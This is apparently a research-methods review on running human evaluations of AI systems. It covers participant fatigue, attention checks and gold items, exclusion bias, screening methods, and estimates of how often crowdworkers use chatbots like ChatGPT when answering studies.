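In theory, short sessions help because tiredness reduces motivation, but neither PRISM nor PluriHarms tests how short they should be. PRISM took 70 minutes on average, and PluriHarms took a median of 65 minutes, with a two-minute break before the 150 harm ratings. If each participant sees the items in a different random order, as in PluriHarms, researchers can compare early and late answers to the same items to see whether quality fell. The random order also stops tiredness from affecting the same items for everyone.

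Readable outputs are easier to check. The programmers in the study by Wen and colleagues had more trouble with code with a complicated structure, although the trained model's programs differed in other ways too. Kirk and colleagues told their models to keep replies to 50 words, partly to reduce fatigue and partly to stop length from influencing the scores. That limit is sensible for comparing opinions on short answers, but the results can't show which model writes better long reports. In a study of long outputs, giving people fewer comparisons and more time is safer than shortening the text.

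A tie option lets people say they have no preference. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), participants marked 39 of 96 pairs of answers as equally good. In the other 57 pairs, their choices agreed with an AI judge's correctness scores 41 times, or 72%. Guessing on the 39 ties would have lowered the expected agreement to about 63%. The study had no group without a tie option, so it doesn't show whether the option made people more careful.

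Krosnick's theory also suggests a drawback to allowing ties, because a tie is an easy answer for someone who doesn't want to think. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend an "unsure" or "cannot judge" option with no penalty for using it, and advise researchers to track how often participants use it. A separate "equally good" button would help distinguish participants who think two answers are equally good from those who can't judge them, such as someone who can't follow two medical answers. Frequent ties suggest low effort when the answers clearly differ in quality, but may be accurate when the answers are similar.

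Fair pay is right in any case, but there is little evidence that it makes participants more attentive. PRISM paid £9 an hour and PluriHarms $15, and participants in both gave inconsistent scores. The way a study pays may matter as much as the amount, because a fixed price per item rewards speed. Liu and colleagues show mathematically that a company can encourage annotators to work carefully by linking pay to measured quality. In their model, as the company checks more answers, a bonus that rises steadily with quality gets closer to the ideal result than an all-or-nothing bonus. They did not test this on workers, and Wen and colleagues found that a bonus for accuracy didn't protect people who lacked the time to check.

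Asking for reasons may make people read more closely, but it can also change their answers. Hosking and colleagues found that people's overall scores reflected specific errors more closely if they had looked for those errors first. This helps if the study is meant to measure accuracy, but it is a problem if the study is meant to measure how ordinary users react, because most users don't work through a list of errors first.

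The reasons people give may also come from a general impression. Participants in that study marked replies to the wrong prompt as less factually accurate, although they had been told to judge the facts regardless of the prompt. They had probably decided that the reply was bad and then found more faults in it. Participants would find it harder to rely on a general impression if they had to identify the false statement and correct it, but this would take longer and cost more.

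## Attention checks and the exclusion of participants

Some participants will skip the reading however well the researcher designs the task. Researchers usually respond by adding attention checks and excluding the people who fail them. Lundmark, Krosnick and colleagues (2025), in *Do Attention Checks Work in Removing Thoughtless Responding?*, found that 42% of 139 articles published in a leading psychology journal in 2019 had excluded people this way. Exclusion costs money, because the researcher has often paid for the discarded answers, and it can itself introduce bias.

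### Types of check and what they miss

An instructed response item tells participants which answer to give, for example "please select 'Slightly disagree' below". Gummer, Roßmann and Silber (2023) found in *Using Instructed Response Items as Attention Checks in Web Surveys* that these items identify people who give the same answer to every question in a grid. But the instruction stands out from the questions around it, so a participant can pass by scanning for such instructions and ignoring everything else.

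An instructional manipulation check, a format that Oppenheimer, Meyvis and Davidenko described in 2009, hides an instruction in a longer text. In one version, a paragraph seems to ask which activities participants do most often, but partway through it tells them to tick only "Other" and write that they read the instructions. Regular participants learn to recognize the format. Careful people can also fail the check, because they may skim a paragraph when the question seems obvious. In a review of the research, *Attention checks and how to use them*, Muszyński (2023) advises against long checks of this kind and recommends ones that participants are unlikely to notice.

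A gold item might be a pair of summaries in which one describes the wrong article. It tests participants on the task itself, so it is more relevant than an instruction to click a button. However, the right answer has to be beyond dispute, so participants who skim can often find it.

In rating tasks, researchers can include a deliberately degraded output, such as a conversation with a chatbot that replies at random, and see whether participants score it lower than the others. This check misses people who notice the bad output but rate the others carelessly.

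A repeated item shows the same comparison twice, ideally with the positions of the two outputs swapped the second time. This check works without a right answer, but it misses participants who follow a consistent shortcut, such as always choosing the longer reply, and it flags attentive participants who have no settled preference.

Response times can reveal the most extreme cases of inattention, since nobody can read two 600-word answers in 20 seconds. But a slow participant may also have been distracted. In *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (Ji, Graham and colleagues, 2022), workers who failed a quality check took slightly longer on average than those who passed, in all three rounds of data collection.

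None of these checks proves that a person is answering, since AI agents can pass most of them.

### How many gold items to use

A participant who clicks at random gets half of all two-option gold items right, so a short check lets many of these people through. Suppose a study has n gold items and allows one miss. Someone who gets each item right with probability r passes with probability

rⁿ + n × rⁿ⁻¹ × (1 − r)

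The first term is the chance of getting every item right, and the rest is the chance of missing exactly one.

| Participant | Chance of getting each item right | Passes with 4 items | Passes with 8 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 95% | 98.6% | 94% |
| Reads half the pairs, guesses on the rest | 72.5% | 70% | 31% |
| Clicks at random | 50% | 31% | 3.5% |

If 200 of 1,000 participants click at random and the rest are attentive, four gold items would leave about 62 random clickers, or 7% of the remaining sample, and remove 11 attentive people. Eight gold items would leave about seven random clickers, or 1%, but remove 46 attentive people.

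Participants who read only some of the pairs are harder to exclude. Most of them pass the four-item check, and nearly a third pass an eight-item check. A stricter rule would exclude more of them, but also more attentive participants.

Questions with more options need fewer gold items. With four options each, a random clicker passes a four-item check only 5% of the time.

The formula doesn't account for participants who use shortcuts. If the better output in every gold item is also the longer one, a participant who always picks the longer output gets a perfect score. The researcher can prevent this by making the worse output longer in half of the items, so that this participant gets two of the four items wrong and fails. Similarly, putting the better output on the left in half of the items and on the right in the other half catches participants who always click on one side.

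### How well checks identify inattentive people

People who ignore an experiment should not be affected by it, and Morning Consult's *Using effective attention checks in surveys* uses this idea to judge attention checks. If a check works well, an experiment should have little effect on people who fail the check and a much larger effect on those who pass.

Lundmark and colleagues' data come from 20 experiments that four laboratories ran five times each on online panels. One laboratory had deleted the data of everyone who failed attention checks, so the analysis used only 66 of the 100 studies, with 194,433 respondents. In those 66 studies, 40% of respondents failed.

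The average effect was 0.06 among people who passed and 0.02 among those who failed, so many of those who failed must have been paying some attention. Excluding them removed two fifths of the data but raised the overall average only from 0.05 to 0.06. The number of statistically significant effects stayed at 57 of 66, as two effects gained significance and two lost it.

The difference in effect size between participants who passed a check and those who failed depended on the type of check. With instructed-response items, which openly tell participants which answer to choose, the effect was 0.04 larger among those who passed. When the instructions were hidden in a longer text, there was no difference. Questions about what the experiment had just shown separated the two groups best, with an effect 0.08 larger among those who passed.

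Different checks can also flag different people. *Within-Subjects Attention Check Study* gave 543 students five checks, four of them taken from a 2025 article by Perfecto and O'Donnell. A hidden instruction caught 17% of the students, and 20% answered incorrectly when asked what is too small if a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase "because it's too small". Only 15 students failed both checks. About 18 would have done so by chance if the failures were unrelated, so there is no sign that the two checks identified the same inattentive group. The trophy question may partly test reasoning. The three simpler checks, such as whether the sky is blue, caught 2% of students or fewer.

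Gordon and Cozzolino (2024), in *Checking the Checkers*, report that every type of check they examined was related to measures of attention, but that the type researchers use most was very poor at separating attentive from inattentive participants. One failed check is therefore weak evidence that a participant was inattentive. Muszyński recommends using more than one check, adding response times for individual questions, and looking carefully at all the data before removing anyone. He concludes that researchers don't yet know enough about attention checks to rely on them uncritically.

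### Checking judgements that have no right answer

If a study asks which reply people prefer, a participant who disagrees with the researcher hasn't made a mistake, so gold items can cover only the obvious cases.

To find careless annotators, a company might have an expert judge some of the same pairs and count how often each annotator agrees. Liu and colleagues show why this works badly for preferences. Suppose 60% of careful people prefer reply A in a given pair, and the expert is as likely as any of them to prefer it. A careful annotator then agrees with the expert 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time, while someone tossing a coin agrees 50% of the time. When 95% of careful people prefer the same reply, a careful annotator agrees about 90% of the time, which is easy to distinguish from 50%.

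Many real comparisons are close, which makes careless annotators hard to identify. On three of the four preference datasets that Liu and colleagues examined, an expert would have to inspect 100 to 500 comparisons per annotator to identify them with reasonable reliability. If each annotator labels 1,000 comparisons a week, that is 10 to 50 percent of a week's labels. The experts might as well do the labeling themselves, although their work would also need checking.

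Liu and colleagues propose repeating some comparisons and checking whether annotators agree with themselves. In their model,

rate of self-agreement = 1/2 + k(1 − d)/2

Here k is the share of comparisons that the annotator judges carefully, and d allows for careful annotators who change their minds. If d is 0.02, a fully careful annotator gives the same answer to a repeated pair 99% of the time, and one who is careful on 80% of comparisons does so 89% of the time. With 50 repeated pairs and two mismatches allowed, the fully careful annotator passes 98.6% of the time and the less careful one passes 8% of the time. This check takes no expert labor and doesn't penalize annotators for unusual tastes.

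However, the formula assumes that an annotator who is careful the first time is also careful the second time. If care varies independently between the two showings, k² replaces k. Someone who is careful 80% of the time would then give the same answer on only 81% of repeats, and the formula would wrongly estimate their care at 64%.

The value of d may also be much higher than 0.02 on close comparisons. If d is 0.3, even a perfectly careful annotator contradicts themselves on 15% of repeats. Comparing annotators who repeated the same pairs is therefore safer than setting one pass mark for every task.

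The model also represents careless annotators as answering at random. An annotator who always picks the longer reply never contradicts themselves, and so appears fully attentive. Repeating a comparison with the sides swapped catches annotators who always click on the left, because they contradict themselves every time, but it misses those who always pick the longer reply. Gold items in which the longer reply is clearly worse can catch them.

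### Degraded systems for ratings

Ji and colleagues developed their check for studies in which people talk to a chatbot and then rate it. A gold item would be a conversation that deserves a high score, but anyone who gives everything a high score would pass. In the researchers' experience, many crowdworkers try this. A ready-made conversation also wouldn't fit a study in which participants rate only their own conversations.

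In one study, each Mechanical Turk worker talked to six chatbots in random order, without being told which was which. Five were real systems. The sixth picked replies at random from unrelated conversations and replaced some of the words in each reply with words from another conversation. Workers rated every chatbot from 0 to 100 on seven qualities, such as whether it was interesting and stayed on topic.

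For each worker, the researchers then tested whether the degraded chatbot had received lower ratings than the others, and excluded the worker if the difference was not significant at the 5% level. A worker who rates everything 90 fails this test, and one who rates at random fails about 95% of the time or more. A harsh or generous worker passes as long as they can tell the degraded chatbot from the others, and workers don't have to agree with each other.

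Between 56% and 70% of workers passed the checks in the three rounds. Among those who passed, the ratings of any two workers who rated the same set of chatbots typically correlated at 0.6 to 0.7. Among those who failed, the correlations were close to random. When the researchers repeated the whole study with the same ten systems, the systems' overall scores in the two rounds correlated at 0.969.

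That correlation shows that the results are repeatable, but not that they are valid. If workers in both rounds had liked long replies, for instance, both rounds would have favored the same wordy systems. Also, because the degraded chatbot talked nonsense, passing the check doesn't show that a worker notices small differences between good systems. A researcher comparing two strong current models could use a subtler test, such as an older model known to be worse, but then a larger number of careful workers would fail by chance.

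### Paying for measured quality

Checks can also determine pay. In the model by Liu and colleagues, a bonus that rises with each matching answer works better than a fixed bonus for everyone who passes, provided the company checks enough answers. Liu and colleagues compare both with an ideal arrangement in which the company can see exactly how carefully each person works.

A fixed bonus for passing attention checks motivates annotators mainly when they are near the pass mark, since someone far above it gains little from extra care. A careful annotator can also miss the bonus through a few unlucky mismatches, and people who dislike risk want higher pay to accept that chance. A bonus that rises steadily with the number of checks passed spreads the risk over all the checks.

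With n checks per annotator, the company's loss relative to the ideal shrinks in proportion to 1/n for the rising bonus and 1/√(n log n) for the fixed one. Going from 25 checks to 100 would cut the loss to about 25% of its earlier size with the rising bonus and about 42% with the fixed one. These percentages are only a rough guide because the rates are mathematical results for large numbers of checks.

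Both bonuses have a drawback that the model leaves out. Paying people for repeating their earlier answers rewards them for following simple rules, such as always choosing the longer reply, and discourages them from changing an answer after reconsidering. A company that pays this way should include gold items on which common shortcuts give the wrong answer, and should exclude honest "cannot judge" answers from the calculation.

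### How exclusion can bias a result

Random assignment makes the groups in an experiment alike on average. If the researcher then removes people because of something that happened during the experiment, the groups may no longer be alike. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018) warn in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* that researchers often distort their results this way without realizing it.

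Excluding participants who fail attention checks can bias a comparison when one system tires people more than the other. In a hypothetical study, 1,000 people rate system X and another 1,000 rate system Y. In each group, half of the people are patient and give an average rating of 4 out of 5, and half are impatient and give an average of 3, so both systems average 3.5. But X writes very long answers, which tire 60% of the impatient people in its group so much that they fail an attention check. Everyone who rated Y passes. After exclusions, X's group has 500 patient and 200 impatient people, so its average rises to 3.71 and X appears to be better than Y.

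Excluding participants is less of a threat to validity if every participant compares both systems, because each exclusion then removes the same person's view of both. It can still change whose opinions count. Suppose 600 of 1,000 participants prefer the system with shorter answers and 400 prefer the other. If 40% of the first group and 10% of the second fail a late attention check, 360 people remain in each group, and the 60–40 preference becomes a tie.

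Lundmark and colleagues' checks all came after the experiment, so this problem may have affected their comparison. Questions about what the experiment had shown people may have looked so effective partly because the version they saw affected whether they answered correctly.

### Checking people before assignment

The safest remedy is to measure attention before assigning anyone to a group. *Analyze the attentive and bypass bias* (Kane, Velez and Barabas, 2023) uses a mock vignette for this, a neutral passage of about 140 words that everyone reads, for example on new limits on ships' sulfur emissions. On the next screen, participants answer at least one factual question about the passage and can't go back to look. The software assigns them to a version of the experiment only after they answer.

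Across five studies, the experiments had stronger effects on people who answered these questions correctly. Some studies left the passage out for randomly chosen participants, and the researchers found no evidence that reading it changed the results. Performance on the questions was somewhat related to age and race, so excluding people who fail can still change the makeup of the sample, but it does so equally in every experimental group.

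For an AI evaluation, the passage could be a practice answer from a system that isn't part of the study. It should resemble the real task in length and difficulty. But the practice may influence participants. If its questions are all about factual details, they may judge the real answers mainly on accuracy. Blackwell and colleagues (2025) analyze this trade-off between the bias from measuring something too late and the bias from drawing attention to it too early.

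Researchers also can't use an early check to identify participants who will get tired later. They can still include later checks and compare the failure rates for each system. A higher rate for one system is useful information about how demanding its outputs are, and it does no harm if researchers don't exclude anyone because of it.

### The case for excluding people

Keeping every participant also has risks. *Careless Responding* argues that careless answers frequently create false relationships between variables or exaggerate real ones, although researchers often assume that they only weaken real ones.

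This can easily happen with rare events. Suppose a survey asks people whether a chatbot has ever given them dangerous advice and whether it has ever insulted them. Among attentive people, 2% say yes to each question, and the two experiences are unrelated. If a tenth of the sample clicks at random, about half of them say yes to each question, and they give most of the yes answers. The correlation rises from zero to about 0.33, and the researcher might conclude that chatbots that insult people also give dangerous advice.

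*Attention! Do We Really Need Attention Checks?* reports five studies in which 1,519 participants made repeated choices. Those who failed a simple check behaved differently from the others on the first choice, so fatigue during the task does not fully explain their failures.

Whether exclusion is justified also depends on what the researcher wants to know. *On the statistical analysis of studies with attention checks* suggests that the natural question is often what effect an experiment would have if participants were also prevented from being inattentive. Dropping those who fail the checks answers this only under certain assumptions. The remaining participants would have to be representative of those excluded, and in the example of the tiring system they are not.

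Excluding inattentive participants makes sense when a developer wants to know which of two answers is more accurate, because inattentive votes are useless for that purpose. But if the developer wants to know how real users will react to long answers, impatience is part of the reaction, and excluding impatient participants would hide a fault in the product.

*Attention by design* (2017) reports that attention checks removed more than 70% of participants in some samples. When so many people fail, the cause may be the check or the recruitment source, and researchers should investigate both before relying on data from the remaining participants.

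### Pew's test of three screening methods

A Pew Research Center study shows how differently screening methods can perform on the same people. Mercer surveyed 11,114 American adults from an online marketplace in November 2024, soon after the presidential election. He let everyone finish and then worked out whom each method would have removed.

One method used trap questions to which the true answer was almost certainly no. Respondents were asked whether they used an invented social network called Fizzypress, received payments from a government agency that closed in 1920, had visited the International Space Station, or had served on a rare type of icebreaker. Between 6% and 10% said yes to each question, and 18% said yes to at least one.

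Another method was Sentry, a commercial prescreening service from CloudResearch. It asks a few questions before the survey starts, examines a written answer, and checks the person's device and location for suspicious signs. It flagged 48% of respondents, most often because of the written answer.

The last method was to ask participants for their name and address and look them up in a national voter file. Only 49% agreed to give these details, and 73% of those had a match in the file, so this method removed 64% of the sample.

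Mercer couldn't know for certain which respondents were bogus, so he measured the quality of the remaining data in three ways. He counted people who said yes to at least 10 of 15 yes-or-no questions, even though few people could truthfully say yes to many of them. He also counted written answers that were gibberish, irrelevant or apparently written by AI. Finally, for 13 questions, he measured how much more often people chose an answer when it appeared first.

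| | No screening | Trap questions | Prescreening | Voter-file matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People kept | 11,114 | 9,151 | 5,745 | 3,977 |
| Said yes to 10 or more questions | 7% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| Gave a problematic written answer | 12% | 7% | 5% | About 12% |
| Average advantage of appearing first | 7 points | 3 points | 4 points | 9 points |

Voter-file matching made the data worse because it removed mostly valid people. Of those who refused to give their details, 3% said yes to 10 or more questions, compared with 12% of those who agreed. Honest people had good reason to protect their privacy, while some bogus respondents supplied details that matched a real voter, who may have been someone else. A strict identity requirement in an AI evaluation could fail in the same way.

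Trap questions did about as well as prescreening while removing far fewer people. One measure favored them because it counts people who say yes too often, and people fail a trap question by saying yes. But they also did slightly better on the order of answers, where they had no such advantage. Trap questions are easy to add to an AI evaluation, but they wouldn't catch someone who answers a background questionnaire honestly and then clicks through the comparisons.

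Screening out bogus respondents made the election estimate less accurate. Donald Trump won by about two points, but the unscreened sample had him tied with Kamala Harris. Harris led by three points after screening with trap questions, six after prescreening and seven after voter-file matching. The valid respondents leaned towards Harris, and the bogus ones had hidden this by favoring Trump. Respondents who gave problematic written answers, for example, favored him by 29 points. In an earlier Pew study about the 2020 election, people who said yes to almost everything mostly claimed to have voted for Joe Biden, who won that year, so Mercer suspects that many bogus respondents name the winner.

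Researchers therefore can't judge a screening method by whether it moves the result closer to the expected answer. It is better to follow Mercer and use a sign of quality that played no part in the screening. In pairwise comparisons that place the outputs at random on the left or right, one such sign is how much more often participants choose an output when it is on the left. If excluding people doesn't reduce that difference, the check is probably removing the wrong people.

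## Participants who consult a language model

A participant who pastes a question into ChatGPT can pass most attention checks, because the chatbot's answer is usually relevant and coherent. Estimates of chatbot use range from 1% of submissions in one study to nearly half of the responses in another, mainly because researchers studied different tasks and counted different things.

### Forms of AI involvement

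In *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, Lin (2026) distinguishes three ways AI can affect a study. In full delegation, an AI agent completes the study. Partial mediation is another name for assisted responding. In spillover, AI changes how people answer even though nobody uses it during the study.

*Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) uses the same three categories and describes several kinds of spillover. People may suspect that their partner in an online game is a language model, and so trust or cooperate with that partner less. Using a chatbot may also influence what people later write without one. For example, spoken language has shifted since the release of ChatGPT, and brief exposure to a language model can make people's later ideas less varied. As AI becomes more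 common, participants may also come to think it is acceptable to use it in studies.

Spillover from past language model use remains after researchers remove assisted responses. A rater who has used ChatGPT every day for a year may find any other style of answer odd, even when rating without assistance. Whether that is an error depends on the study's question, because such raters are a good match for a product whose users have the same habit.

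When researchers tested the better panels, they found that few participants delegated the whole task to AI. Natalia Pinzón told Retraction Watch that the problem extends beyond AI agents to people who use language models to give fraudulent answers.

### Early estimates

The first well-known estimate came from *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023), about six months after ChatGPT's release. The researchers paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 to condense the abstract of a medical research paper into about 100 words. They chose this task partly because it is laborious for people and easy for a chatbot. An earlier study had used the same task to learn how information gets lost when people retell it, which required humans to do the writing.

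The researchers trained a classifier on summaries from the earlier study, which predated ChatGPT, and on 320 summaries they generated with ChatGPT. They then applied it to 46 new summaries, and it rated 21 (46%) as more likely than not to be model-written and 15 (33%) as at least 98% likely.

The range of 33% to 46% reflects only the choice of threshold, not the uncertainty from the small sample. The 95% confidence interval is 20% to 45% for the strict threshold and 31% to 61% for the lenient one. The researchers also logged keystrokes, and the classifier correctly labeled as human all five summaries that workers had typed without pasting. This is some evidence that it rarely flags human writing, but a classifier that wrongly flagged a fifth of human summaries would still get all five right about a third of the time.

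Pasting alone is a poor measure of model use. Workers pasted text into 41 of the 46 summaries, but under the strict threshold the classifier labeled 26 of those 41 as human-written. Many workers had pasted phrases from the original abstract and rearranged them.

In a pilot study that Rilla and colleagues ran on Prolific, 45% of participants copied or pasted on a page with an open-ended question. Some answers were obviously written by a model, and one that the laboratory received included the phrase "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do". But the researchers don't say how many of the 45% had used a model. In the main study, where they blocked pasting and added protection against bots, 4.7% of participants tried to copy or paste.

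*AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (Zulkey, 2024) describes a survey in which Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero asked about 800 Prolific users directly about their use of language models. Of these, 34% said they used them to help with open-ended survey questions. Roughly a quarter of all participants did so sometimes and fewer than 10% very often. The most common reason was needing help to express their thoughts, and many said they used AI when the instructions were unclear.

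The share of participants who use a model can be much higher than the share of answers that come from one. If a third of participants each used a model in one study out of ten, about 3% of responses would be affected.

### Asking indirectly

Participants may hide their use of AI if they think admitting it could cost them work. A list experiment lets them answer without revealing anything about themselves. The researcher shows one random group a list of harmless statements and asks how many are true of them, but not which ones. Another group sees the same list with a statement about using AI added. The difference between the two groups' average counts estimates the share of participants who used AI. If the averages are 1.20 and 1.34, the estimate is 14%.

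In July 2026, Sehgal and colleagues ran a list experiment with Prolific participants in the United States, Britain and Canada. They randomly assigned 504 people to be asked directly whether they had ever used an AI tool to help complete a Prolific study, and 1,996 to receive lists instead. The items on one list were whether the participant's latest study had been mainly about opinions, had included audio or video, and had dealt with politics or current events.

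A list protects people only if few of them would answer "none" or "all", because "all" reveals that the sensitive statement is true. The researchers therefore included in each list one statement that many people would agree with, one that some would and one that few would. About 1% of the people who saw the sensitive statement said all four were true. Each person answered two different lists, only one of which contained the sensitive statement, and the researchers averaged the two estimates to get a more precise result than a single list would give.

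When asked directly, 11.3% of participants said they had used AI on a study. The list experiment gave an estimate of 14.2%. The difference was not statistically significant, so there is no clear evidence that people answered more honestly when the researchers couldn't identify them.

The test was not very sensitive, though. The list experiment had four times as many participants as the direct question, but its confidence interval was wider (9.7% to 18.7%, compared with 8.7% to 14.3%) because answers to the harmless statements add noise. By a rough calculation, the list experiment's true figure could be from 2 points lower to 8 points higher than the direct question's. The question also covered any use of AI at any time, including use that a study had allowed.

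### Evidence from chat histories

Sehgal and colleagues also observed AI use without relying on people's memory or honesty. They went back to 767 people who had donated their ChatGPT histories for an unrelated study and asked for their Prolific records. Of these, 425 agreed, and 408 had usable records. The researchers then looked for ChatGPT messages each person had sent between starting and finishing a Prolific study.

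The records covered more than 127,000 studies between December 2022 and February 2026. Of the 712,930 submissions, 12,564 (1.76%) overlapped with a ChatGPT message, and some of those messages were unrelated to the study. A language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, classified the overlapping exchanges by whether ChatGPT had supplied or materially added to an answer. It flagged such help in 7,100 submissions (1.0%).

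The classifier matched the lead author's judgement on 88 of a random sample of 100 overlapping submissions. Its errors can't change the overall result much, because the rate would have been only 1.76% even if every overlapping message had been a request for an answer.

Of the 408 participants, 68% had used ChatGPT on at least one study, but only 13.5% had used it on 2% or more of their submissions. The 21 heaviest users, about 5% of the group, accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. Excluding them, only 0.4% of submissions were assisted. These figures imply that even the heaviest users had help on only about one submission in 20.

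People who completed more studies per day were no more likely to use ChatGPT in any given study, so doing studies for a living doesn't seem to be the cause. Heavy use of ChatGPT in daily life was a better predictor. Assistance was also more common in longer and better-paid studies. The researchers found no increase in assistance over the three years.

Participants mostly asked for help with particular questions. They had a single exchange with ChatGPT in 40% of the assisted submissions. In the rest, the time between the first and last messages was typically 29% of the study's duration.

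The kinds of answers ChatGPT supplied are a concern for AI evaluations. It contributed to a subjective answer, such as an attitude, preference or evaluation, in 55% of assisted submissions, and helped with knowledge, comprehension or reasoning in 52%. The answer was a choice, a rating or another bounded format in 53% and free text in 58%. One submission can fall into several categories. Researchers therefore can't assume that participants will answer without ChatGPT just because a study only asks for choices or ratings.

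Researchers approved 99.6% of AI-assisted submissions for payment, compared with 99.7% of the others. Sixty of the assisted submissions with a payment decision came from studies whose instructions explicitly prohibited AI, and researchers paid for all 60. The researchers may not have noticed the AI use, but participants had little financial reason to follow the instructions.

### How far the 1% applies

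The figure comes from one platform and one chatbot. About three quarters of the 408 participants also used another AI service, such as Gemini or Claude, more than once a month, and the researchers did not have those histories. If the other services together provided as much help as ChatGPT, the rate would be about 2%. The ChatGPT histories presumably also omit deleted chats.

Selection could instead make the estimate too high, because everyone in the group used ChatGPT at least weekly, compared with 63% of people in the follow-up survey. If the remaining 37% never asked ChatGPT for help and completed as many studies as the others, the rate for the platform would be about 0.6%. People who often cheated may also have been less willing to share their Prolific records, which would make the estimate too low, although those who declined used ChatGPT about as much as those who agreed.

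The histories also suggest that survey answers understate AI use. If 63% of Prolific participants use ChatGPT weekly, and 68% of those have used it on a study at least once, then at least 43% of all participants have done so, three times the list experiment's estimate. The people who shared their histories may be unusual, but participants can also easily forget one question they asked two years ago, or not think of it as help. So a person's answer about whether they have ever used AI is a weak guide to how much of their data it affects.

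### Why the estimates differ

Research from 2025 falls between the early estimates and the chat histories. For *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, Asher, Gold and colleagues (2026) recorded keystrokes in three studies with 928 Prolific participants. They flagged people who pasted text or pressed too few keys for the length of their answer, then checked by hand whether each flagged person could have typed it. About 9% of participants submitted answers consistent with the use of AI or some other outside source, even though the researchers had taken steps to deter this.

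| Source | Platform and date | What the figure counts | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues | Mechanical Turk, 2023 | Summaries that a classifier judged model-written | 33–46% |
| Zhang, Xu and Alvero, described by Zulkey | Prolific, by 2024 | People who reported using models for open-ended answers | 34% |
| Asher and colleagues | Prolific, 2025 | People whose text came from AI or another outside source | About 9% |
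| Sehgal and colleagues, direct question | Prolific, 2026 | People who reported ever using AI on a study | 11% |
| Sehgal and colleagues, list experiment | Prolific, 2026 | The same, without identifying individuals | 14% |
| Sehgal and colleagues, chat histories | Prolific, 2022–2026 | Weekly ChatGPT users who had ever used it on a study | 68% |
| Sehgal and colleagues, chat histories | Prolific, 2022–2026 | Submissions with help from ChatGPT | 1.0% |

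The highest and lowest figures for Prolific, 68% and 1%, come from the same group of participants. The 68% is the share of participants who had ever used ChatGPT on a study, and a typical participant in the group had many hundreds of chances to do so. The 1% is the share of submissions that involved ChatGPT, which is closer to what a researcher running a single study needs to know.

The task explains much of the remaining difference. A chatbot can summarize a medical abstract in seconds, but consulting one for a short multiple-choice survey would often take longer than answering the questions. The 127,000 studies probably include many such surveys. Sehgal and colleagues say that their results are compatible with higher rates on selected tasks.

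The best estimate for a planned evaluation is therefore the one from the most similar task. For short comparisons on Prolific, 1% or 2% is a reasonable starting point. For studies that ask for written explanations, the 9% is more relevant and is close to the 8% that Xu and Malkin flagged on the same platform. A long, well-paid evaluation with confusing instructions could have an even higher rate.

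### Effects on test scores

In the studies by Asher and colleagues, participants who had outside help scored up to 1.5 standard deviations higher than the others. If scores follow a bell curve, that would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 93rd percentile. The same participants answered questionnaires less consistently, so they seem to have been less careful when they had to answer for themselves. A researcher who kept only the people with the best test scores would keep many participants who had outside help.

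They were also more than twice as likely to share a location with another participant. The researchers suggest that some may have been using proxies, which hide where a person is connecting from.

Asher and colleagues simulated an experiment with assistance at the rate they had observed, and found that it could reduce the measured effect by 10% and increase the number of participants needed by up to 30%. The smaller effect would explain most of that increase, because detecting an effect 10% smaller requires a sample about 23% larger.

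Assistance can reverse an effect, as well as weaken it, if it is more common in one group. Suppose a developer compares how well two systems explain a subject by giving people a quiz afterwards. Among unaided participants, those taught by system A score 0.2 standard deviations higher than those taught by system B. But B's explanations are confusing, so 20% of its group ask a chatbot for the quiz answers, compared with 5% of A's group. If asking a chatbot adds 1.5 standard deviations to a person's score, B's average rises by 0.3 and A's by only 0.075. B's group then scores slightly higher than A's, even though B explained the subject less well.

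An evaluation could plausibly fail this way, since participants told Zhang, Xu and Alvero that unclear instructions were a reason for using AI. Random assignment doesn't prevent it, because the difference between groups arises after people are assigned.

### Effects on opinions and written answers

When people write opinions with a chatbot's help, their answers become more alike. Zhang, Xu and Alvero compared model-written answers with human ones from three studies that predated ChatGPT. Zulkey reports that people used more concrete and emotional language, including more dehumanizing language about Black Americans, Democrats and Republicans, while the models' answers were more neutral and abstract. If people used AI to answer a workplace survey about discrimination, their employer might wrongly conclude that there was no problem.

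Veselovsky and colleagues' classifier identified the source of test summaries with 99% accuracy, which they saw as a sign that ChatGPT's summaries lacked variety. Rilla and colleagues add that models tend to reflect the dominant patterns in their training data, which overrepresent Western, educated and wealthy populations. If members of an international panel consult a model, their answers could therefore sound as if they came from one country.

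If using a language model makes participants' answers more alike, it can hide the difference an AI evaluation is meant to measure. For example, researchers might compare the variety of stories written by people with the variety of stories written by a model. If 30% of the "human" stories come from a similar model, the comparison will understate the difference between people and the model. A study of whether readers prefer human writing would have the same problem.

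Consulting a chatbot can distort the opinions a study records even when participants only choose an option. If a participant doesn't tell the chatbot their opinion, its answer is only a guess, and research on survey answers generated entirely by AI gives some idea of how accurate such guesses are. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith and colleagues (2026) at the Pew Research Center tested "digital twins", language models meant to answer as particular people would. The models estimated public opinion poorly and made especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a chapter of the same report, found that the models also exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

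In the survey by Zhang, Xu and Alvero, Black and Republican participants were also more likely to report using AI, as were men, college graduates and newer Prolific users. If that is still true, the people who most often ask a chatbot include people whose views it predicts worst. The overlap is only suggestive, because the two studies are about two years apart and Pew's models had a profile of the person they were imitating. A participant's chatbot may have no such profile, or it may have a lot of information from earlier conversations.

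A small share of assisted answers usually has a small effect on an overall percentage. Sehgal and colleagues cite a projection by Westwood and Frederick in which assistance in 4.4% of responses raised a result by 2.3 percentage points. In a simple mixture, the assisted answers would have to differ from the rest by about 52 points to produce that change. A gap that large is possible when a chatbot nearly always gives the same answer to a question, but not when its answers resemble people's.

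### When models check models

Developers often use human judgements to test whether a language model can label or grade text reliably. If the people giving those judgements consult a language model, the test becomes circular, because the developers are comparing the model's answers with another model's, or even with its own.

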